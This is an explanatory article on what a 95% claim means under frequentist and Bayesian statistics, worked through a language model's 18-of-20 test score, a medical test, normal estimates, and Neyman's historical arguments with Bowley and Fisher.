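# What a 95% claim means: frequentist confidence and Bayesian probability

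## What does a 95% claim say under each reading?

Researchers who estimate an unknown quantity from limited data usually report a range around their best estimate and a percentage, most often 95%. A pollster, for example, may put a party's support between 34% and 40%. The percentage expresses uncertainty, but statisticians can mean two different things by it because there are two ideas of what a probability is.

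In frequentist statistics, a probability is the share of times something happens over many repetitions. A frequentist 95% therefore describes the method used to produce the range. If researchers collected new data again and again and applied the same method each time, 95% of their ranges would contain the true value. In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses how plausible something is given the available information. A Bayesian 95% is the probability that the true value lies inside the reported range, given the data and what was plausible beforehand. Particle physicists have historically favoured the frequentist kind, while cosmologists more often use the Bayesian, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026).

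### A model that answers 18 of 20 questions

Suppose a developer gives a language model a test of 20 questions and it answers 18 correctly, scoring 90%. The developer usually wants to know how the model would do on the whole population of questions from which those 20 were picked, such as all school algebra problems. The proportion it would get right over that population is its underlying accuracy. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", the performance on the fixed set of questions in the test.

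Statisticians call a fixed unknown quantity of this kind a parameter and write it θ, the Greek letter theta. The data are the answers, 18 right and 2 wrong. To reason from the data to the parameter they need a statistical model, which is a mathematical description of how data like these arise and has nothing to do with the language model that took the test. The simplest one for this case treats each question as an independent random draw from the population, with the same probability θ of a correct answer each time. The number of correct answers, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

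P(X = k | θ) = (20 choose k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)²⁰⁻ᵏ

The upright bar means "given". Capital X is the score before anyone runs the test, when it could be anything from 0 to 20, and small x is the observed score, here 18. If θ were 0.9, the formula would give a probability of 28.5% for a score of 18 and 12.2% for a perfect score.

Those percentages describe repeated sampling: what would happen if the developer drew a fresh set of 20 questions from the same population, tested the same language model and recorded the score, many thousands of times. Nobody has to carry out the repetitions, because their results are calculated from a statistical model. The assumptions of that statistical model therefore matter, and they include more than the formula. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that there are also assumptions about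 how researchers collected and analysed the data and chose which results to present, and that many of these go unmentioned.

### Two probabilities

The frequentist claim starts from a confidence procedure, a rule that turns any possible data set into an interval. C(X) is the interval the rule gives for the score X. The procedure's coverage is the proportion of repeated data sets for which the interval contains the parameter. Its nominal level is the coverage its users claim for it, such as 95%, and a confidence interval is the interval it gives for the observed data.

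The Bayesian claim needs some other ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over θ before the data come into account. The likelihood is the binomial formula again, now with the score held at 18 and θ free to move:

P(x = 18 | θ) = 190 × θ¹⁸ × (1 − θ)²

This comes to 0.285 at θ = 0.9 and to 0.028 at θ = 0.7, so an underlying accuracy of 90% predicts the observed score about ten times as well as one of 70%. The word invites a mistake, as Greenland and colleagues warn: a likelihood is a probability of the data given the parameter, and not a probability of the parameter. To get the latter, a Bayesian multiplies likelihood by prior and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This is Bayes' theorem:

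p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over θ after updating on the data. A credible interval is a range of θ values that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%.

The two claims can now stand side by side.

Coverage: P(θ in C(X) | θ) = 0.95, for every θ

Posterior probability: P(θ in C | x) = 0.95

The parameter and the data have switched sides of the conditioning bar. In the first line, θ is fixed at some value and the score X varies from one imagined test to the next, so the ends of the interval vary too. The probability is about where the interval will land. The line includes "for every θ" because nobody knows the true value, so the rule has to work for all possible values. The claim assumes only the statistical model.

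In the second line the score stays at 18, so the interval stays put as well, and the uncertainty is about θ. That doesn't mean the language model's accuracy wobbles. Haußmann and colleagues describe the parameter here as random in an epistemic sense: it has one value, and the distribution records how much is known about it. The price is an extra assumption. Greenland and colleagues note that such an interval needs everything that a confidence interval needs and, on top of that, a prior. (The two figures are related all the same, since a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average when the averaging follows the prior.)

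The first line goes back to the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) gave the practical statistician three steps: observe the data, calculate the two limits from them, and state that the parameter lies between the limits. Someone who always follows these steps with 99% limits will be right about 99% of the time in the long run. This holds even if each problem has a different parameter and a different kind of data, provided the statistician uses the right probability law for the data in each case.

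### Three intervals for the same score

The textbook procedure for a proportion takes the observed score s, here 18/20 = 0.9, and goes out 1.96 estimated standard deviations on either side, because that distance encloses 95% of a bell curve:

s ± z √( s(1 − s)/n ), with z = 1.96 and n = 20

The result runs from 0.769 to 1.031, but accuracy cannot exceed 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found this problem on a real benchmark of 20 questions, in which language models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the textbook intervals extended beyond the possible range. Others shrank to a single point, because the formula gives an interval of zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

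The problem is harder to see in larger samples, but it remains. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the textbook procedure's true coverage for 100 trials at a nominal level of 95%. Coverage is 95.2% when the true proportion is 0.106 but only 91.1% when it is 0.107. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927.

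Wilson's interval contains every value of θ for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of θ. The difference from the textbook rule is that the standard deviation comes from the candidate θ and not from the observed score:

|s − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ)/n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ s + z²/(2n) ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / [ 1 + z²/n ]

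For 18 correct out of 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 0.699 to 0.972. The interval extends further below 0.9 than above it because scores vary more around an accuracy of 0.70 than around 0.97.

With only 21 possible scores, anyone can check the coverage by hand. The table lists the Wilson interval for each score and how often that score would occur if the underlying accuracy were 0.90.

| Score out of 20 | Wilson interval | Probability of the score if θ = 0.90 | Contains 0.90? |
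|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.839 to 1.000 | 12.2% | yes |
| 19 | 0.764 to 0.991 | 27.0% | yes |
| 18 | 0.699 to 0.972 | 28.5% | yes |
| 17 | 0.640 to 0.948 | 19.0% | yes |
| 16 | 0.584 to 0.919 | 9.0% | yes |
| 15 or fewer | ends at 0.888 or lower | 4.3% | no |

The rows with a "yes" add up to 95.7%, which is the coverage at θ = 0.90. The textbook procedure has 87.6% coverage there, partly because its interval for a perfect score is the single point 1. The sum falls to 92.5% at θ = 0.95 and 85% at θ = 0.992. As θ changes, scores enter or leave the "yes" rows one at a time, which makes the coverage jump. Brown and colleagues explain that noticeable jumps are unavoidable for any rule that gives one definite interval for each score. So for a count of right answers, such a rule can't have exactly 95% coverage at every θ, as the definition requires. Its coverage can either vary around 95% or never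 fall below it.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, makes the promise. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a score of 18 or better would have a probability of just 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a score of 18 or worse would:

P(X ≥ 18 | θ = lower end) = 0.025

P(X ≤ 18 | θ = upper end) = 0.025

The solutions are 0.683 and 0.988. They can also be found from the beta distribution, where Beta(a, b) is a curve between 0 and 1 with height proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The lower end has 2.5% of Beta(18, 3) below it, and the upper end has 97.5% of Beta(19, 2) below it. The guarantee makes the procedure conservative, with coverage of 98.9% at θ = 0.90. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because this one is wider than necessary.

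For the credible interval, take a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. That is Beta(1, 1), a flat line. Multiplying it by the likelihood leaves a curve proportional to θ¹⁸(1 − θ)², and this is another member of the same family. The general rule is that each right answer adds one to the first number and each wrong answer adds one to the second:

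Beta(1 + 18, 1 + 2) = Beta(19, 3)

The curve peaks at 0.9. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 0.696 to 0.970. Any other range that holds 95% of the posterior is also a 95% credible interval, and the shortest runs from about 0.72 to 0.98.

### What each interval entitles a reader to say

Rounded to whole percentages, the Wilson interval and the equal-tailed credible interval both run from 70% to 97%. A developer could print the same range beside the score in either case, but would need to explain it differently.

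The Wilson interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. Its 95% claim means that if we repeated the test many times, each time with 20 questions from the same population, and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's underlying accuracy. This holds for most values that accuracy could have.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which here runs from 68.3% to 98.8%, allows a firmer claim. If we repeatedly tested the model on 20 questions drawn from the same population and calculated a range each time by this procedure, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the model's underlying accuracy in the long run, whatever that accuracy is.

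The 95% credible interval means that if every underlying accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, and the model then answered 18 of 20 questions correctly, there is a 95% probability that its underlying accuracy lies between 69.6% and 97.0%.

Only the last of these gives a probability for the accuracy of this model after this test. The first two are about a procedure, and Neyman refused to turn them into a probability for a range already calculated.

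The difference matters when someone has to make a decision. A company that wants to know whether this model's underlying accuracy exceeds 80% can use the posterior, Beta(19, 3), which puts the probability at 82%. Neither confidence interval gives such a probability. But the 82% depends on the flat prior, and a company with good reason to expect lower accuracy would need a different one. An organisation that tests hundreds of models a year may instead want to know how often its published intervals will miss the true accuracy. Coverage addresses this directly, without requiring a prior for any of the models.

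Both readings assume that the statistical model is right, here that the questions are independent random draws from the population that θ describes, each with the same chance of a correct answer. Neither accounts for bias in the measurement, such as a faulty answer key or questions that the language model saw during training. Haußmann and colleagues note that such systematic error persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the assumptions behind it.

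## How are the two 95% figures related, and when do they agree?

For 18 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval and the uniform-prior credible interval were almost the same, although 95% means something different for each. Under any proper prior, the coverage of an interval procedure, averaged over the prior, equals its posterior probability, averaged over the data that the prior predicts. In a single case, though, the two percentages can be far apart.

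### The averaging identity

For any rule C(X) that turns data into intervals and any proper prior (one with a total probability of 1), we can imagine many runs of the same process. In each run, we draw a value of θ from the prior, then a data set X from the statistical model with that θ. There are two ways to calculate the share of runs in which C(X) contains θ.

One way is to group the runs by parameter. Among the runs with a given θ, the proportion of successes is the coverage at that θ, or Cover(θ). Weighting each value by the prior gives

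P(θ in C(X)) = ∫ Cover(θ) p(θ) dθ

The other way is to group the runs by data set. Among the runs that produced a given x, the proportion of successes is the posterior probability that C(x) contains θ, or Post(x). Each data set now counts according to how often it turns up, p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ, and so

P(θ in C(X)) = ∫ Post(x) p(x) dx

Both integrals count the same successes, so they must be equal:

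∫ Cover(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫ Post(x) p(x) dx

This is Bayes' theorem again, because p(x | θ) p(θ) and p(θ | x) p(x) are two ways to write the probability of the same pair. (For data that are counts, the integral over x becomes a sum.)

If C is a 95% confidence procedure, Cover(θ) is 0.95 for every θ, so the left side is 0.95 under every proper prior and the posterior probability of C averages 95% over data sets. If C gives 95% credible intervals, the right side is 0.95, so its coverage averages 95% over the prior. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove the result for credible intervals in a few lines, provided the likelihood correctly describes how the data arise.

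Average coverage is arguably closer to practice than coverage at a fixed θ. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, point out that hardly anyone repeats one experiment over and over. Statisticians use a procedure on a series of different problems, each with its own θ. The "prior" in the identity can then be the actual distribution of θ across those problems. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) calls coverage over such a series "labwise coverage". 95% credible intervals are guaranteed to have 95% labwise coverage when the investigator's prior matches the actual distribution. A procedure with 95% coverage at every θ has 95% labwise coverage whatever the distribution.

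Bayesians also have a reason to care how often their intervals contain the true value. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, imagines a computer program that reports 90% confidence on average while only 70% of its intervals contain the true value. Such a program is flawed even if its intervals are Bayesian, perhaps because it leads users to priors that are too narrow. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) credits a 1984 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin with the point that it makes sense to check the frequency properties of any inference, Bayesian or not.

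### A medical test that is right 95% of the time

The simplest example has a parameter with two values, ill and well. A medical test gives a positive result to 95% of ill people and a negative result to 95% of well people. The rule is to conclude "ill" after a positive result and "well" after a negative one, so its "interval" is a single value. This is a 95% confidence procedure because it is right 95% of the time whichever value the parameter has.

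Suppose that 1% of the population is ill and that 10,000 people take the test.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Well | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Coverage is calculated along the rows, where 95 of 100 ill people and 9,405 of 9,900 well people get the right answer, or 95% in both cases. The columns give the posterior probability, which is about 16% for a positive result (95 of 590 people are ill) and 99.95% for a negative result (9,405 of 9,410 are well). In total, 95 + 9,405 = 9,500 of the 10,000 people get the right answer, so the average is 95%, as the identity requires.

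A doctor who told each person with a positive result that they were 95% likely to be ill would overstate the risk about sixfold, even though the test was performing as its makers promised. The doctor would be applying a percentage that describes the rows, which separate ill people from healthy people, to the column of positive results.

A frequentist can also accept the 16%, because the prior here is a frequency that anyone can count, and 16% is the share of ill people among those who test positive. That share depends on how common the illness is, while the coverage stays at 95% in each of these examples. If 10% of people were ill, a positive result would be right 68% of the time. In a clinic where half the patients were ill, positive and negative results would each be right 95% of the time, so coverage and posterior probability would agree for every patient.

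The average can also hide failures in the other direction. Someone who skipped the test and called everybody well would be right about 99% of this population but would have zero coverage among people who are ill.

### An estimate with a standard error of 1

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose an estimate x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value θ, with a standard error, or standard deviation of the estimate, of 1. The usual 95% confidence interval is x ± 1.96, and its coverage is exactly 95% at every θ.

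Now let the prior for θ also be normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). (The second number in this notation is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.) Multiplying likelihood by prior gives

p(θ | x) ∝ exp(−(x − θ)²/2) × exp(−θ²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − x/2)²)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is another normal curve, with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. The posterior mean lies halfway between the estimate and 0 because the data and the prior are equally informative. The posterior probability of the confidence interval is the area under this curve between x − 1.96 and x + 1.96.

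| Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Posterior probability under the N(0, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0.74 |

With an estimate of 3, the posterior mean is 1.5. The confidence interval starts at 1.04, only 0.65 posterior standard deviations below that mean, so 26% of the posterior probability is below the interval. A true value of 3 is rare under this prior, so an estimate of 3 is more likely to come from a smaller θ and a large positive error, but the confidence interval is not adjusted for this.

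Large estimates are uncommon, however. Over the whole two-stage process, x follows a normal distribution with variance 2. About 74% of estimates fall within 1.6 of zero, where the interval's posterior probability is above 95%, and only 3.4% lie more than 3 from zero. Averaged over all estimates, the posterior probability is 95%. Anyone who looks only at striking estimates sees mainly cases where it is below 95%.

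When the estimate is 3, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89. Harris and Breheny use the same set-up at the 80% level and find that the credible interval's coverage is above 80% where the prior density is high, below 80% where it is low, and exactly 80% on average.

The two figures get closer as the prior gets wider. For an estimate of 3, the posterior probability that x ± 1.96 contains the true value is 0.74 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, 0.93 when it is 2, and 0.95 when it is 10.

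### Exact agreement

The flat prior is the limit of this widening and gives equal weight to every value from minus infinity to plus infinity. It is improper, because its total is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1, but Bayes' theorem still gives a proper posterior here, N(x, 1). The match with the confidence interval is then exact for every data set. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, derives this match from the difference x − θ. The difference follows N(0, 1) both when θ is fixed and x varies, and when x is fixed and θ varies according to the posterior, so in both cases it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with a probability of 95%.

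The argument works in any location problem, whether or not the data are normal. In these problems, changing θ shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape, and flat-prior credible intervals of a fixed form have exact coverage. If the spread σ of normal data is also unknown, the prior proportional to 1/σ reproduces the usual Student's t intervals. Bayarri and Berger note that the two kinds of interval coincide throughout the standard normal linear model, which includes ordinary regression. Many routine intervals can therefore be read either way. But not every rule with 95% coverage in a location problem has a 95% posterior probability for each data set, since a rule can reach that coverage by doing well on some data sets and badly on others.

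Exact agreement is rare outside such problems. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) write in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* that only "a handful of very special cases" allow both constant coverage and constant posterior probability, even when the prior can be chosen freely.

Particle counts can be used to set an upper limit on the rate of a signal. When there is no background, the flat-prior Bayesian and frequentist 90% limits are identical, at 2.30 after no events and 3.89 after one. With a known background of three expected events, the limits can differ. After no events, the Bayesian limit is still 2.30, but the simple frequentist recipe subtracts the background and gives −0.70, an impossible rate. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) likewise finds that Bayesian intervals for such counts often have reasonable coverage, but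 frequentist bounds are generally poor guides to posterior probability.

The counting example also shows that averages under a flat prior need careful interpretation. Heinrich and colleagues define such an average as the limit of averages under uniform priors over longer and longer ranges. Very large signal rates dominate this limit, so the average coverage can be 90% even though the coverage at every rate is 90% or more. They call the result "of academic rather than practical interest" for this prior.

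### Agreement in large samples

With enough data, most priors stop mattering. The formal result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Write θ₀ for the true value and θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. By the theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the number of observations n grows:

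posterior of θ ≈ N( θ̂, 1/(n I(θ₀)) )

The approximation holds in a strong sense. As the sample grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of θ values shrinks to zero, with probability approaching 1. The usual large-sample confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96/√(n I), with the information I estimated from the data, so the central 95% of the posterior approaches the same interval.

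The standard conditions are:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the statistical model includes that distribution.
- The number of parameters is finite and does not grow with the data, and θ₀ is not at the edge of its possible range.
- The likelihood varies smoothly with θ, and the Fisher information at θ₀ is positive.
- Enough data can tell θ₀ apart from values that are not close to it.
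- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀.

For test scores, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the theorem leads to the textbook interval. The next table compares a score of 18 out of 20 with the same 90% score on a test of 2,000 questions. It includes a sceptical prior, Beta(5, 5), centred on an accuracy of 50% and with about as much weight as ten earlier answers.

| Interval | 18 of 20 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
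|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.769 to 1.031 | 0.887 to 0.913 |
| Wilson | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.886 to 0.912 |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.696 to 0.970 | 0.886 to 0.912 |
| Credible, Beta(5, 5) prior | 0.603 to 0.897 | 0.884 to 0.911 |

The sceptical prior lowers both ends of the interval by seven percentage points or more on the short test, but by only about a fifth of a point or less on the long test.

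The two figures also converge faster than one might expect as the sample grows. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that John Hartigan showed in 1966 that the coverage of an equal-tailed credible interval differs from its nominal level by at most a constant divided by the sample size, n. Berger finds this "rather astonishing" because it holds for essentially any prior that rules nothing out, whereas the error would ordinarily shrink only like 1/√n.

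In Ghosh's expansion of the posterior, the prior's main effect has size 1/√n and depends on the prior's slope near the estimate. A sloping prior moves probability from one tail to the other, so for an interval that cuts off both tails, the gain at one end roughly cancels the loss at the other.

The conditions can fail in ways that more data will not fix. If the statistical model is wrong, the posterior often still becomes a narrow bell curve, but its width may not match the real variation of the estimate. The conditions can also fail when the number of parameters grows with the data. Bayarri and Berger discuss a classic problem of Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, in which an instrument measures each of n objects twice and the aim is to estimate the variance of its errors, σ². Each object has its own unknown mean, so every new object adds a parameter. Under one standard prior, the posterior concentrates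 around half the true variance, so the coverage of its credible intervals would eventually fall to almost zero. A prior proportional to 1/σ fixes the problem.

### Priors built to match coverage

Some statisticians choose a prior for the coverage it produces, an approach B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers started in 1963. They studied one-sided limits, such as "θ is below this value with 95% probability", because errors in the two tails can't cancel there. With an arbitrary prior, the coverage of such a limit differs from its nominal level by order 1/√n. A matching prior reduces the error to order 1/n, as *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) explains.

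For a single continuous parameter θ, only Jeffreys' prior does this. It is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, and Harold Jeffreys had proposed it for other reasons. Ghosh explains the result intuitively by re-expressing θ on a scale φ that stretches where the Fisher information is high and shrinks where it is low, so that the information is the same everywhere. For large samples, estimating φ is then like estimating a normal mean with a known standard error, where a flat prior gives a match. Converting that flat prior back to the θ scale produces Jeffreys' prior.

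For test scores, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½), and 18 right answers out of 20 update it to Beta(18.5, 2.5), which gives an equal-tailed 95% interval from 0.716 to 0.979. But *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that the matching result needs care with discrete data, and no prior can remove the jumps in coverage that counts cause. With 50 trials, the coverage of a slightly modified Jeffreys interval drops to 88.4% at the worst values of θ, though Bayarri and Berger calculate that it stays close to 95% when averaged over neighbouring values.

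The medical test is a more practical case. Nobody knows the prevalence and the test's error rates exactly, so the probability of illness after a positive result must also be estimated. Bayarri and Berger describe a method that gives each of the three rates a Jeffreys prior, draws 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting probabilities.

Their simulations used samples of only 20 for each rate. When half the population was ill and the test was right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy people, the Bayesian intervals missed the true value on one side in 2.8% of the simulated data sets and on the other in 2.4%. A standard frequentist method based on log odds missed in 0.04% and 4.4%. So a Bayesian calculation can be the easier way to get a good confidence interval.

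Matching becomes harder with several parameters. Ghosh shows that the right prior can depend on which parameter is of interest, so a prior that matches for a mean need not match for the ratio of the mean to the spread. Closer matching, with an error of order n^(−3/2), is impossible in some problems, such as estimating the correlation between two normal quantities with known means and variances. A prior chosen this way is a tool for producing intervals, and is hard to interpret as anyone's opinion about θ before seeing the data.

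### One-sided p-values

Many papers report p-values, and these have a Bayesian counterpart too. Suppose a study estimates the difference θ between two groups. The one-sided p-value is the probability, if θ were exactly 0, of an estimate at least as large as the observed one. For an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, it is 0.023. Under a flat prior the posterior is N(2, 1), and the probability that θ is below 0 is also 0.023. The p-value equals the posterior probability that the true difference has the opposite sign to the estimate:

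P(X ≥ x | θ = 0) = P(θ < 0 | x), under a flat prior

*Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) derives this equality for two groups of normal data with a known variance. *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure* (2025) reports that the equality holds approximately for other one-parameter models under Jeffreys' prior.

The more common two-sided p-value counts large estimates in both directions, so the probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate is half of it. In *Simple Methods for Estimating Confidence Levels, or Tentative Probabilities, for Hypotheses*, Wood (2018) uses invented scores from two populations, with averages of 6.3 and 6.0. With ten people from each, the two-sided p-value is 0.673, which gives a 34% probability that the population with the lower sample average has the higher mean. With 400 from each, the p-value is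 0.004 and the probability is 0.2%. Wood calls such figures "tentative probabilities" because they require a flat prior.

Statisticians disagree about how important this match is. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, take it as a reason to keep using p-values. Berger regards it as "more a mathematical curiosity than something fundamental". The normal example supports Berger's caution. Under the N(0, 1) prior, an estimate of 2 leaves a 7.9% probability that θ is negative, over three times the one-sided p-value. In a field where true differences are usually small, researchers who treated half the two-sided p-value as the probability that an effect has the opposite sign would be too sure of its direction.

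The match also doesn't hold for the hypothesis that θ is exactly 0. A smooth prior gives any single value zero probability, so a Bayesian who takes that hypothesis seriously must assign it some prior probability. Berger notes that two-sided p-values and posterior probabilities then usually differ greatly.

### Why equal numbers can make different claims

In the earlier example, the estimate was 3 with a standard error of 1. The interval from 1.04 to 4.96 has 95% coverage and, under a flat prior, a 95% posterior probability. If the researcher then learns that true effects in this field follow N(0, 1), the posterior probability falls to 74%. The coverage is still 95% because it doesn't depend on how common different effects are. The two claims are therefore different, even though both figures are 95% under the flat prior.

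The two intervals can also differ because of the choice of scale. Someone might care about θ², the probability that a language model gets two randomly chosen questions right. Squaring the ends of a confidence interval for θ gives a confidence interval for θ² with the same coverage. But Ghosh points out that a prior that is uniform for a proportion is not uniform for its square. If the uniform prior is on θ², the credible interval for θ after 18 right answers out of 20 starts at 0.708 instead of 0.696. The difference is small here, but anyone who uses a uniform prior to avoid making assumptions still has to choose a scale.

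For normal data, the flat prior is the one that gives the interval x ± 1.96 a 95% posterior probability whatever the estimate x is. Under this prior, an effect of a million is as plausible as an effect of one before any data are seen.

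## Why did Neyman refuse to give a computed interval a probability?

With a N(0, 1) prior and an estimate of 3, the interval from 1.04 to 4.96 had 95% coverage but a posterior probability of only 74%. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, rejected the step from "95% of such intervals contain the parameter" to "this interval contains it with a probability of 95%". Someone without a prior may be tempted to take that step because they can't calculate the 74%. Neyman's definition of probability ruled it out, and other statisticians have since found examples in which people who take it are badly wrong or contradict themselves.

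### A rule for making statements

Confidence intervals first appeared in English in a paper about surveys, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934). Neyman argued that survey researchers should choose their samples at random, and criticised two Italian statisticians who had hand-picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts to represent the whole country. He also wanted a way to draw conclusions about a population from a random sample without using a prior, because he considered the usual priors arbitrary.

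In Neyman's construction, the statistician first finds, for each possible value of the parameter θ, a range of data that would occur at least 95% of the time if that value were the true one. On the 20-question test, the range for an accuracy of 0.90 could be scores from 16 to 20, which have a combined probability of 95.7%. On a graph with the data along one axis and θ along the other, these ranges form a band, which he called the confidence belt. The point given by the true θ and the data falls inside the belt at least 95% of the time. Once the data arrive, the statistician draws a line across the graph at the observed score. The part of the line inside the belt is the confidence interval.

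Neyman's proof begins with an unknown prior and shows that the 95% does not depend on it, as on the coverage side of the averaging identity. But the 95% is an average over all possible data sets and does not describe any one of them.

Neyman called the 95% a "confidence coefficient" and defined it as the probability of being right when applying "a certain rule of behaviour". A seed-testing station, for example, could announce that it works with a fixed confidence coefficient of 95%. The figure would apply to all of the station's statements together, not to its statement about one batch of seed. Neyman was not completely strict about this in 1934, when he allowed that one could "roughly describe the position" by claiming 99 per cent confidence that θ lies between the limits.

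Neyman later became stricter. In a 1941 paper quoted in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), he denied that the statistician concludes or believes that θ is in the interval. The statistician decides to "behave as if we actually knew" that it is. All the reasoning takes place earlier, when someone derives the procedure. Neyman called this inductive behaviour. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he explained it as adjusting our actions to what we observe, in contrast to the "inductive reasoning" of his rival Ronald Fisher. In a passage that appears in *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015), the Bayesian Bruno de Finetti called the term inductive behaviour "simply a slogan" that marked Neyman's distance from Fisher and the Bayesians.

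### Bowley's and Fisher's objections

Neyman read the 1934 paper to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Arthur Bowley, a pioneer of sample surveys, proposed the vote of thanks and wondered aloud whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 have some quality, and the method gives limits of 80 and 120 per thousand for the population. Bowley wanted to know the chance that the population's proportion lies between these limits. As far as he could see, the method showed only that either the proportion was between the limits or something improbable had happened. Weighing these possibilities would require judging how likely the various proportions were before seeing the sample, and this was the prior that Neyman claimed to have eliminated.

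Neyman accepted most of this. Bowley was asking Bayes's question, he replied, and its answer has to depend on a prior, so nobody who insists on that question can get any further. He had solved a different problem. To explain it, he imagined a bag with an unknown proportion p of black balls, from which a statistician draws three balls, putting each one back. Before the first draw, the statistician writes down what to state after each possible result. With 95% Clopper-Pearson limits, the list would be:

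| Black balls drawn | Statement about p |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.71 |
| 1 | between 0.01 and 0.91 |
| 2 | between 0.09 and 0.99 |
| 3 | at least 0.29 |

Someone who always follows this list will make a false statement at most 5% of the time, whatever the bags contain. But Neyman conceded that once the statistician had drawn three black balls, he could tell no more about p than Bowley could.

The two men therefore agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about which question a statistician should answer. Brewer, in *The Second Controversy*, suspects that others accepted confidence intervals mainly because Neyman was so clearly right about the Italian sample.

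Fisher objected for a different reason. He believed that one could sometimes get a probability for a parameter without a prior, which he called fiducial probability, but only with methods that use all the information in the data. In Neyman's theory, any rule with the right coverage qualifies, even if it leaves some of that information out. Fisher told the meeting that this led to "the loss of uniqueness in the result", with a danger of inferences that seem to contradict each other. Fisher (1935) added that using a less informative estimate amounts to arbitrarily discarding part of the data and treating the rest as the whole.

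This objection is a bigger problem for people who read the 95% as a probability than for Neyman. Two rules can both be right 95% of the time and still give different intervals for the same data, which is a contradiction only if each 95% is read as a probability for θ.

### Why the probability is 0 or 1

Neyman gave his fullest reply three years later, in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. Suppose a statistician has drawn a sample and calculated limits of 1 and 2. Is there now a 95% probability that θ lies between 1 and 2? "The answer is obviously in the negative", Neyman wrote. θ is a constant that either lies between 1 and 2 or doesn't, so the probability is 1 or 0.

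For Neyman, only things that could come out differently in a random experiment have probabilities between 0 and 1. The thousandth decimal of π isn't random, even though he didn't know it. The average income of Londoners in 1935 was also a fixed number. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was therefore 0 or 1, and the only way to tell which was to find out the income. He thought such probabilities "entirely useless", because a plain inequality expresses the same thing.

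Before the sample is drawn, the ends of a confidence interval could take many values, so it makes sense to ask how probable it is that they will fall on either side of θ. Once the data are in, both ends are fixed numbers, like θ. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, pointed out that a probability statement about random quantities usually stops being true when someone replaces them with particular values. For example, the probability of rolling at most 4 with a fair die is two-thirds, but after someone has rolled a 6, it makes no sense to say that 6 has a two-thirds probability of being at most 4.

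Neyman compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank. The owner knows how often the bank wins in the long run, whatever the gamblers choose to bet on. But learning that the ball has stopped at number 1 doesn't help the owner guess how they have bet. In the same way, a statistician who has calculated the limits can't use probability theory to work out the true value of θ.

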